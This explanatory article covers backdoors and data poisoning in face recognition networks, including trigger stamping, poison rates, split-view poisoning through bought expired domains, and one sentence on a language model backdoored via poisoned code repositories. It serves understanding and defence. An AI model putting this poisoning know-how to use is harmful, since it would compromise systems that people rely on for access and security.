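# Backdoors in face recognition networks and the security of their training

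## How face recognition networks work and what a backdoor is

Face recognition software compares faces in photographs or video to establish who someone is. People use it to unlock phones and approve payments, and employers and border agencies use it to control access. In verification, the system compares a person's face with the stored record for the identity they claim. In identification, it searches a gallery of records for a match. Modern systems do both with deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. A training procedure sets those weights from example images.

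A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into such a network. When an image contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a certain pair of glasses, the network produces the result the attacker wants. On other images, it recognises faces as well as any other network.

### From camera image to match

Suppose Maria, who manages an office building, walks up to a door that uses a camera and face recognition to decide whether to let her in. In *SoK*, a survey that includes its own experiments, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built a typical system of this kind. Its dimensions give a rough idea of what happens to her picture.

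A face detector takes in the camera image at 640 × 640 pixels and outputs a box around each face and five landmarks, which in most systems are the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A simple geometric transformation then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes always land in the same two places, 30% and 70% of the way across and a third of the way down. This alignment step takes little computation and can improve accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) report in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* that it raised the accuracy of one well-known network from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors, on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test built from photographs of 5,749 people.

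Next, an antispoofer scores a 224 × 224 crop as a live face or as a photo, screen or mask. One antispoofer that Le Roux and colleagues trained on clean data had an equal error rate of 2.8%, which means that it wrongly rejected 2.8% of live faces and wrongly accepted 2.8% of fakes at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

If Maria passes, the feature extractor turns her aligned face, now 112 × 112 pixels in colour, into an embedding of 512 numbers. The system already holds an embedding from her enrolment, when she stood in front of a camera and went through the same steps. The matcher compares the two by cosine similarity:

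$$\cos\theta = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the embeddings, the dot multiplies them number by number and adds the products, and the bars denote length. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The door opens if the result exceeds a threshold set by the operator.

The detector, the antispoofer and the extractor are separate networks, each with its own training data.

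### What a convolutional network computes

All three are usually convolutional networks. An image is a grid of numbers, and a convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of weights, the kernel, across it. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes*, give the formula for their face network, which without its index for image regions is

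$$y_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i k_{ij} * x_i\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input grid (the red channel, say), $y_j$ the $j$-th output grid, $k_{ij}$ the kernel that connects them, $b_j$ the constant, and $*$ the sliding multiplication. The output is large wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern, for instance a dark-to-light edge. Pooling layers then keep only the largest value in each small square, which shrinks the grid and makes exact position matter less. Kernels in the next layer work on grids of edges and so respond to combinations of edges. After several layers the network has values that depend on the whole face.

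Sharing a kernel's weights across the image suits faces because the details that distinguish them are small and can shift a little. The corner of an eye looks much the same a few pixels to the left, so one kernel can cover both positions. Sharing also requires far fewer weights. A 3 × 3 kernel over a colour image has 27, while a single unit connected to every pixel of Maria's aligned face would have 37,632. The drawback is that in an aligned face, a mouth never appears where the eyes belong. Taigman and colleagues, in *DeepFace* (2014), therefore gave different positions their own weights in several layers. Their network had more than 120 million parameters, and they trained it on four million images. Sun and colleagues chose a compromise in which the third layer shares weights only within small regions and the fourth does not share them at all.

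Training starts from arbitrary kernels and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. This procedure doesn't restrict kernels to facial features, so if a spectacle frame or a coloured square in the corner of the picture predicts the right answer in the training data, training will produce kernels that detect it as readily as ones that detect a nose.

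### Naming known people and comparing strangers

The most direct way to train a face network is as a closed-set classifier, with one output for each person in the training data. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to one. VGG-Face is a network of this type. In *Deep Face Recognition*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman collected 2.6 million images of 2,622 people to train it. A classifier trained this way can name only those 2,622 people. It has no output for anyone else, such as a new employee, so it spreads the probabilities for a stranger's face over the people it was trained on.

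Sun and colleagues had already avoided this problem with DeepID. They trained networks to name thousands of celebrities, then removed the output layer and kept the 160 numbers computed just before it. Combining these features from 60 networks, each given a different patch of the face, they reached 96.05% accuracy on LFW, which shared no people with the training set. A later, larger version trained on more celebrities reached 97.45%. When they instead used a network's 4,349 class outputs as features for comparing strangers, accuracy was only about 66%.

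Whether a network is closed-set or open-set depends on how people use it as well as on its design. The early backdoor experiments used the same networks as closed-set classifiers. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained DeepID from scratch, and only the last layer of VGG-Face, to identify 1,283 people from YouTube videos.

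Taking embeddings from a classifier's inner layer is indirect. *FaceNet* (2015) noted that "one has to hope" the layer works for new faces, and the layer often produces thousands of numbers per face. *FaceNet* instead trained its network on triplets, each containing two pictures of one person and one of somebody else. The loss pulls the embeddings of the matching pair together and pushes the third away. The resulting embedding has 128 numbers and is trained specifically for comparing faces.

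The terms "closed-set" and "open-set" have a second meaning in biometrics. In *DeepID3* (2015), closed-set identification means that everyone who appears before the camera is in the gallery, and open-set identification means that some people are not. Backdoor researchers such as Le Roux and colleagues call a system open-set when it is used on people who were not in its training data. Maria's door is open-set in that sense even if only enrolled staff ever use it.

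### Margin losses

Triplets become unmanageable in large datasets because the number of possible combinations explodes. Margin losses return to classification during training but make the task artificially harder, so that the embeddings end up well separated. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced one of the most widely used. For a single image, the loss works out as

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_j - \cos(\theta_y + m)]}\Big)$$

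The label $y$ is the correct person for the image, and the sum runs over every other person $j$ in the training set. Training averages $\ell$ over a batch of images. During training, the last layer holds one vector per person, which acts as the centre of that person's images. The network scales centres and embeddings to a fixed length, so the scores depend only on the angles between them. The angle between the image's embedding and the centre of person $j$ is $\theta_j$, and the angle to the correct centre is $\theta_y$. The scale $s$, set to 64, increases the differences between scores. The new parameter is the margin $m$, set to 0.5 radians, or about 28.6°.

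Take a training set of two people and an image that lies 30° from its own centre and 60° from the other.

| | Angle used for the correct person | Cosine × 64 | Other person's score | Probability of the correct person | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No margin | 30° | 55.4 | 32.0 | almost exactly 1 | below 0.000000001 |
| Margin of 0.5 | 58.6° | 33.3 | 32.0 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

With the margin, training treats the image as if it were 58.6° from its centre and keeps pulling it closer. Without it, the image would already be classified correctly and training would not move it. The penalty applies only during training, so the system at the door uses the real angle, which is now smaller than it would have been.

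*CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle. With a margin of 0.35, which Deng and colleagues found best for CosFace, the image above gets 0.866 − 0.35 = 0.516, compared with 0.520 under ArcFace. The two losses differ more at other angles, but the idea is the same.

Deng and colleagues saw the effect in the angles, which started at around 90°, as expected with random weights, and finished at around 30°. With the same network and training data, ArcFace scored 95.15% on a test with large age gaps between photographs, and plain softmax scored 92.33%. After training, engineers delete the layer of centres and keep only the extractor.

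### Error rates and the choice of threshold

A matcher's false match rate is the share of pairs from different people that it classifies as the same person, and its false non-match rate is the share of pairs from the same person that it classifies as different people. Many papers use the terms false acceptance and false rejection instead.

An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but this increases false non-matches. The IJB-B benchmark, with photographs and video frames of 1,845 people, has 10,270 same-person comparisons and about eight million different-person ones. To allow one false match per 10,000 different-person comparisons, the operator sets the threshold so that only about 800 of those pairs have similarity scores above it. At that setting, the best extractor of Deng and colleagues accepted 94.2% of the same-person pairs. Its false non-match rate was therefore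 5.8%, or about 600 pairs wrongly rejected.

The tolerable false match rate depends on how the system is used. A rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable at a door where people state who they are. When a system searches a gallery of 10,000 people, the same threshold produces an average of one false match for each stranger who walks past.

Both rates are measured on ordinary pictures. If the benchmark contains no triggers, a network that gives wrong results only when a trigger is present can have normal error rates.

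### What counts as a backdoor

Chen and colleagues gave backdoors a formal definition for classifiers, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the two quantities involved compactly. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ a test image, $y$ the person it really shows, $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added, and $y_t$ the person the attacker wants the network to name. Then

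$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x))=y_t].$$

A backdoor works if the network's clean accuracy stays close to that of an untampered network and its attack success rate is high; Chen and colleagues give above 90% as an example. They also measure the success rate with a wrong trigger, which should be zero. If any pair of sunglasses made the network identify the wearer as Maria, the operator would soon find out, and people who knew nothing of the attack could get in by accident.

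An open-set extractor outputs no names, so the definition of a backdoor has to be adjusted. Le Roux and colleagues define the attack success rate as the false match rate on pairs of different people with the trigger present. In an All-to-One attack, both people show the trigger, and one of them is an accomplice who enrolled while wearing it. In a Master Face attack, only one person shows the trigger, and the other enrolled normally. The backdoor must also leave the error rates on ordinary pairs almost unchanged.

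All of this applies regardless of how the backdoor was inserted. An attacker with access to the trained network could edit its weights, but most research concerns data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds or alters training examples and the victim trains the network.

### Stamping a trigger and choosing a label

A poisoned example consists of an altered image and a label. In the notation of Le Roux and colleagues, slightly rearranged, the attacker replaces a clean pair $(x, y)$ with

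$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\big(\alpha\,t + (1-\alpha)\,x\big), \qquad y' = A(y).$$

The pattern $t$ is the trigger image. The mask $M$ is 1 at every pixel the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the trigger's opacity. $A$ is the rule for the label. If a skin pixel has brightness 200 and the trigger has brightness 40 there, full opacity gives 40, while $\alpha = 0.3$ gives 152, a light tint. Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays at 200. A mask that covers a patch gives something like a sticker or a pair of glasses, while a mask of all ones spreads a faint pattern over the whole face. Le Roux and colleagues attacked extractors with patches at full opacity and with a wave pattern at 0.3.

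The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has tampered with, so 50 images in 10,000 is a rate of 0.5%.

With poison-label poisoning (Abbasi and colleagues call it "dirty-label"), the attacker stamps the glasses onto pictures of many different people and labels all of them "Maria". Because the glasses are the only thing the faces have in common, the network quickly learns to associate them with that label. The method's weakness is that anyone who looks at the pictures can see that they show different people.

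Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct. The attacker stamps the glasses only onto pictures of Maria, so a reviewer sees Maria in glasses, labelled as Maria, and has no reason to object. However, the network is less likely to learn the trigger, because it can already predict the label from Maria's face. An attacker who can alter images but not add any is also limited to the target's existing images. MS1MV2, a common training set, has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, or about 68 per person.

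### Other attacks on the same door

A backdoor is one way for Tom to get through the door as Maria. Someone has to tamper with the network before it goes into use. When Tom then puts on the chosen glasses, which can be an ordinary pair from a shop, the network identifies him as Maria. If a friend wears the same pair, the network identifies the friend as Maria too. When Tom isn't wearing the glasses, the network identifies him correctly.

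Tom could use an adversarial example against a network that nobody has tampered with. Kilany and Mahfouz define this as a small change $\epsilon$ to an image such that $f(x)=y$ but $f(x+\epsilon)\neq y$. He would run an optimisation to find a pattern that makes the network more likely to identify his face as Maria's, and could print it on spectacle frames. Other researchers had done this before 2017. Chen and colleagues point out that those frames had to be made for each wearer, whereas with a backdoor the same glasses work for anyone who knows about them.

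Tom can carry out a presentation attack without any mathematics by holding up a printed photograph of Maria, playing a video of her on his phone, or wearing a mask of her face. The extractor makes no error, since the face in front of the camera does look like Maria's. The antispoofer is meant to stop this kind of attack.

Finally, Tom could poison the training data just to do damage, for example by shuffling the names on a large part of it. The network would then mistake people for one another. It might lock Maria out and let a random visitor in, but Tom would have no reliable way to get in himself, and an ordinary accuracy test would expose the problem. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on poisoning mostly had this aim and often assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the training set, such as 20%.

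An attacker can combine a presentation attack with a backdoor. For example, Tom's printed photograph could carry a trigger that makes a backdoored antispoofer score it as live. Le Roux and colleagues also test FIBA, a mask pattern computed to work on clean extractors. An accomplice wears it at enrolment, Tom wears it later, and the system matches them. From the outside this looks like an All-to-One backdoor, but no one has tampered with the training, so a search of the training data for poisoned images would find nothing.

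## Why face recognition is a common target and who can tamper with its training

Face recognition controls access to phones, payments, buildings and borders, so people have reasons to plant backdoors in it. Researchers have also used it as a standard test case for backdoors since 2017. Their papers often begin with the example of a border gate or a banking app, so it is easy to mistake the number of these papers for a measure of how often people attack real systems.

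### What an attacker stands to gain

Chen and colleagues described the problem in 2017 with payment apps, passport checks and office badge systems in mind. Their example of a victim is an employee whose face opens most of the rooms in a building. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, called face recognition systems "prime targets" because, unlike operating systems, these networks were not designed to security requirements or audited for vulnerabilities before deployment.

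Phones, airports and border agencies increasingly depend on face recognition. It has become the dominant biometric on smartphones, according to *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition*, a review of work up to 2025. More than 43% of airports use biometric boarding, according to the airport technology company SITA, cited in Biometric Update's *Middle East airports accelerate end-to-end biometric passenger journeys*. US Customs and Border Protection has screened the faces of a billion travellers, according to Biometric Update's *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all*. A federal rule of October 2025 extends the agency's face comparison at airports, and the agency plans a complete entry and exit system within three to five years, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *CBP Will Soon Require Photos, Biometrics From Foreign Nationals* (2025). The evidence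 on payments is thinner. Biometric Update's *Biometrics projects scale to meet great expectations, from borders to payments* cites big investors' forecast of a wave of adoption rather than a count of users.

Britain's new border gates show how much can depend on face recognition. Until now, the gates have compared a traveller's face with the passport placed on the reader. On 6 October 2026 the UK began to drop the passport scan at East Midlands Airport, and it plans to upgrade all 13 airports with such gates by early 2027, according to Legit.ng's *UK Announces New Airport Entry System for International Travellers*. Airlines send the passport photographs of eligible British passengers due that day, and the gate searches them for a match to the traveller's face. The head of Border Force, in UKNIP's *Brits to use facial recognition instead of scanning passports*, described this as a one in tens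 of thousands check instead of a one in 60 million check.

Moving from verification to identification means an attacker no longer has to present a document in somebody's name. An All-to-One attack would still be difficult, because the attacker would need an accomplice whose passport photograph showed the trigger and who was due to land that day. Border Force officers also remain at the gates. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, argues that the danger grows as such officers lose the final say, because they can no longer stop a wrong match from opening the gate.

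### Why researchers keep using faces

Faces are convenient for experiments because celebrity photographs are plentiful, trained networks such as VGG-Face are free to download, and a pair of glasses makes a natural trigger. Le Roux and colleagues call face recognition a "frequent target" of backdoor attacks, referring to attacks in published research.

Researchers have also chosen what to test partly for convenience. Unnervik compares eight earlier experiments, half of which used VGG-Face. Five were purely closed-set, two were partly open-set, and only one was fully open-set. More evidence is therefore needed to show that the early success rates apply to an open-set system like the one on Maria's door.

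### Who handles a network before it reaches the door

Suppose a university crawls the web for photographs of faces and labels them automatically with an existing face network. A start-up downloads the collection, trains an extractor on it and puts the extractor online. The firm that installs Maria's door downloads the extractor, checks its accuracy and connects it to a camera. Unnervik uses a chain like this to identify three roles an attacker could have, which are supplying the data, running the training and supplying the finished network. Anyone who hosts the files in between could also tamper with them. The detector and the antispoofer may each come from a similar chain of different companies.

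*A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses* (Le Roux, Bourbao and colleagues, 2024) describes outsourcing the training and hosting of face networks as common practice. Unnervik says people rely on others' models largely because computing is expensive, citing a language model that took 1.72 million hours of processor time. Face networks need much less; Le Roux and colleagues trained their extractors on four high-end graphics processors. Labelled photographs are probably the scarcer resource, since they are expensive to collect and raise privacy concerns.

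The table compares six training regimes. In practice they overlap, for instance when a contractor starts from a public model and trains it further on scraped images.

| Training regime | What the attacker must control | What the attacker could know | What the victim still controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house data | One member of the data team, or an account that can add images | As little as the images they add; an insider may know much more | Network, loss, starting weights, all other images |
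| Scraped public dataset | Some of the web pages, or a copy that others download | The public list of images and names, but not who will train on it or how | Network, loss, any filtering of the images |
| Training by a contractor | The contractor, or its computers | Everything about the training, but perhaps not who will enrol | Acceptance tests and enrolment |
| Fine-tuning a public model | The published weights, or the site that hosts them | The original network, but not the victim's own data | The later training and its data |
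| Self-supervised pretraining | Some unlabelled images, or the pretrained network | The pretrained network if they supply it, but not its later use | The labelled data and the network added on top |
| Federated training | One or more participants | Their own data, but not other people's | The rule for combining contributions |

An attacker on an in-house team needs little knowledge or access. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can add between five and a few dozen images. Corrupting one person who collects pictures for a badge system would be enough. The experiments with glasses, described in the next section, showed that such an attacker can succeed.

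A contractor can do everything this insider can, and can also change the loss, the labels and the batch size. The customer can test the finished network, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs would be normal. An attacker who publishes a model has similar freedom, but the backdoor must survive any further training by the victim. Dumford and Scheirer consider an intruder who breaks into a computer already running the network and alters the network's weights, which requires no training data.

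Self-supervised pretraining changes the attacker's options because it uses no labels. In many methods, the network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same photograph. Developers later add a small classifier trained on labelled data. An attacker who poisons the pretraining pictures cannot attach a false name to any of them. A malicious supplier of the pretrained network has more power. In *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), such a supplier had full access to a clean network, 24,939 face images and ten reference pictures of the target category, but did not know what the victim would use the network for and could not interfere with the later training. The tests covered race, emotion and age, so the results don't carry over directly to recognising individuals.

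In federated training, many phones or organisations train copies of a network on their own pictures, and a central server combines the results. The pictures never leave their owners, so whoever runs the server can't check them for triggers. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that a malicious participant can poison the data without direct access to the shared network, which makes it harder to find out who was responsible.

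### Datasets that change after someone labels them

Many public datasets consist only of web addresses and labels. The maintainers leave out the pictures for reasons of copyright, privacy or storage, and each user downloads them separately. These datasets may therefore be less safe than they seem, even though thousands of people use them and somebody might notice a problem.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called split-view poisoning, which exploits the gap between when a dataset's maintainer records an image's address and when others download the image. For example, a maintainer visits a page, sees a photograph of an actor and records the address with the actor's name. Some years later, the website's owner stops paying for the domain, and an attacker buys it and returns a different picture from the same address.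 The published list hasn't changed, so everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's picture under the actor's name. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download it.

Three of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied contain faces. To find expired domains, they looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then worked out which images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains that were for sale.

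| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Buyable images, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |

These shares are large by the standards of poisoning research. Le Roux and colleagues backdoored an extractor by poisoning 0.05% of its training images. The attacker can choose only the pictures, not the names attached to them, but this still allows what amounts to poison-label poisoning. Someone who controls 50 web addresses listed under one actor's name can fill them with pictures of 50 different people wearing the same glasses.

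Getting 50 addresses under one name is harder. VGG Face covers 2,622 people, so the 4,400 images on domains that can be bought average fewer than two per person. The attacker would need a lapsed domain that had hosted many pictures of one celebrity, such as an abandoned fan site. Carlini and colleagues counted images per dataset, not per person, so it is unclear how often such a domain comes up for sale.

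One study tested the effect of fixed labels on a different kind of network, which matches images with captions. Replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of a dataset of about 400 million, while keeping the original captions, made the network mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. This supports the claim that an attacker can work with fixed labels, but it is not a test of a face backdoor, because the attack aimed at particular pictures and used no trigger.

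Carlini and colleagues also measured whether anyone still downloads these lists. They bought six domains per dataset, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. VGG Face had at least three full downloads a month and FaceScrub at least seven. The counts began in August 2022, and use of the lists may have fallen since.

A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, would expose a swapped picture. FaceScrub and PubFig publish hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. Strict checking also rejects harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million captioned images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring exact matches would have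 left a developer with only a third of the dataset.

### Withdrawn datasets and wrong names

Developers can avoid dead links by downloading a packaged copy of a dataset that includes the pictures. An attacker can't change such a copy by buying a domain, but developers have to trust everyone who made, edited or hosted it.

Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million celebrity photographs, in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, but copies and edited versions continued to circulate. One of these is MS1MV2, a version that Deng and colleagues cleaned for ArcFace. Le Roux and colleagues still used MS1MV2 to train the extractors in their 2025 study, and obtained it through the face.EvoLVe software library. Because Microsoft withdrew the original, a developer who downloads a copy of MS-Celeb-1M today has no official version to check it against.

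The names in these collections are also unreliable. Fei Wang, Liren Chen and colleagues estimated in *The Devil of Face Recognition Is in the Noise* (2018) that roughly half the labels in the original MS-Celeb-1M were wrong. Networks tolerate random errors surprisingly well because the wrong pictures under a name have little in common and pull the network in different directions. They don't tolerate poisoned pictures in the same way, because those pictures share a trigger. Random errors also make poisoning harder to detect. If a reviewer finds a stranger's face under an actor's name, the most likely explanation is a mistake by the software that collected the picture.

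### The record of real attacks

No one has publicly documented a neural backdoor in a deployed face recognition system. As of 2024, Unnervik knew of no real attack that used a backdoor in the weights of a publicly released network. At least one real product outside face recognition has been backdoored as a demonstration. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the language model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the model's developers used for training.

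Malicious code in model files is a separate problem from backdoors in the weights, and there are many examples of it. A security firm found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, a site where people share trained networks, whose files could run harmful code when a user loaded them. Some were probably experiments by other researchers. Hugging Face responded with a file format that cannot carry this kind of code. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers and look much like those of any other network.

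Carlini and colleagues searched for split-view poisoning by looking for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, among domains with more than ten images, they found one, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found none in a larger dataset, LAION-400M. A direct search is better evidence than a lack of reports, but neither dataset is a face dataset, and the search could not have detected tampering by an insider or a dishonest contractor.

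The lack of known cases is some evidence against widespread, careless use of backdoors in face recognition. If attackers had compromised many systems and used them often, investigators would probably have traced at least one break-in to a network by now. The evidence is weaker against backdoors that are less likely to be discovered.

The absence of known cases is very weak evidence against the existence of a few backdoors that their owners rarely use. Suppose Tom walks through Maria's door once, wearing the right glasses. The log shows an ordinary entry by Maria. If she later proves that she was on holiday, the operator will probably blame a false match, which every face recognition system produces now and then. To find the backdoor, somebody would have to suspect the network and examine it, and few operators have the access or expertise to do that. Known cases may also be absent because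 attackers prefer methods that take less preparation, such as a stolen badge or a good mask, but their absence is almost as consistent with a handful of backdoors being in place and nobody having looked for them.

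## Poisoned images in networks trained to name a fixed set of people

Researchers have no documented real attack to study, so they have had to poison networks themselves. In 2017, Chen and colleagues tested what their weak insider could achieve. Tom, the insider in this example, knows neither the network nor the other training pictures. He can only add some of his own, labelled as Maria.

### The data and the two networks

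Chen and colleagues used YouTube Aligned Faces, a set of frames from 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They set some images aside for making poisoned images, so that the attacker never used a picture from the training set. They also kept ten images per person for testing.

Chen and colleagues trained DeepID from scratch. Some people had many more images than others, so each epoch (a pass through the data) used 90 random images of each person, 115,470 in total. After 450 epochs without poison, DeepID named the right person in 97.83% of the test images. Frames from one video are often nearly identical, and Chen and colleagues describe splitting the data by image rather than by video. Many test images therefore probably had close copies in the training set, which made the test easier.

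The VGG-Face network kept its published weights, and only a new last layer was trained. Without poison, its accuracy was 99.56%. This setup simulates a victim who starts from a clean network, so the poison can affect only the last layer.

An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target's name a probability above 0.85.

### One photograph as the trigger

In the simplest attack, the trigger is one particular photograph. Chen and colleagues picked a photograph at random, such as one of Kevin Satterfield, and made five copies with faint random noise, changing no pixel by more than 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. They labelled the copies "Louisa Baileche" and added them to a training set of 600,000 images, a poison rate of about 0.0008%.

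In all ten runs of this experiment, the network gave the false name to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

The 100% success rate overstates the danger, because the test images were nearly identical to the poisoned ones and the network only had to memorise one photograph. A camera at a door never takes the same picture of Tom twice, and changes in pose and lighting alter pixels far more than this noise did. The attack would mainly suit somebody who can feed an image file straight into the system.

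### Cartoons, noise and glasses

A pattern is more useful to an attacker because it works on many faces. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, each blended over the whole picture, and two kinds of glasses pasted over the eyes. The attacker can make the pattern faint in the poisoned images, so that a reviewer is less likely to notice it, and stronger when using the backdoor.

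| Trigger | Opacity in training, then in use | DeepID | VGG-Face, last layer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One photograph | not applicable | 5 images, 100% | 5 images, 100% |
| Random noise | 20%, 50% | 115 images, 97.4% | 11 images, 99.9% |
| Hello Kitty | 5%, 20% | 230 images, 95.7% | 1,154 images, 92.7% |
| Purple sunglasses, solid | 100%, 100% | 57 images, about 90% | 230 images, 93.1% |
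| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 20%, 100% | 57 images, above 90% | 1,154 images, 95.1% |

Each cell gives the number of poisoned images and the attack success rate. The widely quoted figure of "around 50" images comes from the 57 poisoned images with sunglasses. Fifty images in 600,000 is a poison rate of about 0.008%, and 57 is just under 0.01%.

These rates make the attack look more improbable than it is, because the poisoned images all carry the same name. The average person in the dataset has about 470 images. If Maria has that many and Tom adds 57 poisoned ones, about one in nine of the pictures labeled with her name shows someone else in purple sunglasses. About ten of the 90 pictures drawn for her in each epoch are then poisoned, so training uses poisoned pictures more than 4,000 times over 450 epochs.

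Not every pair of glasses worked this well. With large black-framed reading glasses, faint in the training images, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 7.25%. A medium-sized pair reached 22.13% with 115 images. Every pair tested passed 90% only with 577 images, a poison rate of about 0.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. They didn't test this, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023) supports it, having found on other kinds of images that trigger size contributed more to success than the poison rate did. The reading glasses may also be harder to learn because many people wear dark frames. If the training set contains many of these people under other names, the frames are a poor clue to Maria.

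With DeepID, clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% in all the experiments with glasses. The largest drop came from training on 1,154 images overlaid with Hello Kitty at 2% opacity, which reduced clean accuracy to 95.59%. A cartoon that faint barely changes a picture, so the training set contained over a thousand nearly ordinary faces labeled with the wrong name.

### Why training picks up the trigger

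The loss rewards any feature of an image that predicts the label, and a short calculation shows how this favours a pair of sunglasses. The last layer receives a list of numbers $h$ that describes the image. It multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $w_j$ for each person $j$ to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. With the usual loss, $-\log p_y$ for an image labelled $y$, one training step changes the weights by

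$$\Delta w_y = \eta\,(1-p_y)\,h, \qquad \Delta w_j = -\eta\,p_j\,h \quad (j \neq y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In other words, the step adds the image's features to the weights of the labelled person and subtracts them from everyone else's, and the change is large when the network is wrong.

Early in training, the network gives each of the 1,283 people a probability of about 0.0008. A picture of Tom in purple sunglasses, labelled "Maria", therefore adds almost the full $\eta h$ to Maria's weights. Part of $h$ comes from Tom's face and part from the sunglasses. The next two poisoned pictures show Ahmed and then Julia in the same sunglasses. The sunglasses part is the same every time, so it accumulates. The face parts differ, and hundreds of clean pictures of the three under their own names push Maria's weights away from their faces. After enough steps, the sunglasses alone raise Maria's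 score above everyone else's.

Training also adjusts the earlier layers, which develop kernels that respond more sharply to purple lenses. The pasted sunglasses are easier to detect than Maria's face because they hardly vary, while her face changes with angle, lighting and expression. When a picture contains no such sunglasses, the sunglasses part of $h$ is close to zero, so Maria's new weights add almost nothing to her score and the network recognises people as before.

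### How much of this explanation researchers have tested

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) provide the most direct evidence on faces in *Fine-Pruning*. They measured how strongly each unit in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored DeepID network responded to clean and triggered faces. Some units were inactive on clean faces and active when the sunglasses were present, as expected if training had built a separate detector. But a backdoor can work without one, since the network still had 97.4% clean accuracy and a 99.8% attack success rate when they forced it to handle both tasks with the same small set of units.

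The evidence that networks learn triggers faster than ordinary categories comes from images other than faces. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with nine different attacks. For all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean images, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. But their poison rate was about a thousand times that of Chen and colleagues. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also reports exceptions for BadNets, an attack that usually stamps a small solid patch on the picture. In those cases the network learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones but still ended up with a working backdoor. Glasses are more like a patch than a faint overlay, so faster learning is the least certain part of the explanation for faces.

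Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived the effect on clean accuracy mathematically. They studied a single artificial neuron that separates two classes:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

The sign of $f$ decides the class. In this model, clean data alone give $\beta = 0$, so the squared term has no effect. Poison makes $\beta$ nonzero, and if the direction $u$ has aligned with the trigger, the squared term detects the trigger. When the poison rate $\pi$ is small, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi A^2$, where $A$ is the trigger's strength relative to the natural variation in the data. The squared term's effect on a triggered image is proportional to $\pi A^4$, compared with $\pi A^2$ if the features cannot adapt.

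An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned images therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger against fixed features, but only about three times stronger against features that adapt. In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, so using a tenth as many poisoned images reduces the change to about a hundredth. Seddik and Seddik tested the predictions on pictures of digits, clothes, ships and birds, but not faces, mostly through simulated data with the same statistics.

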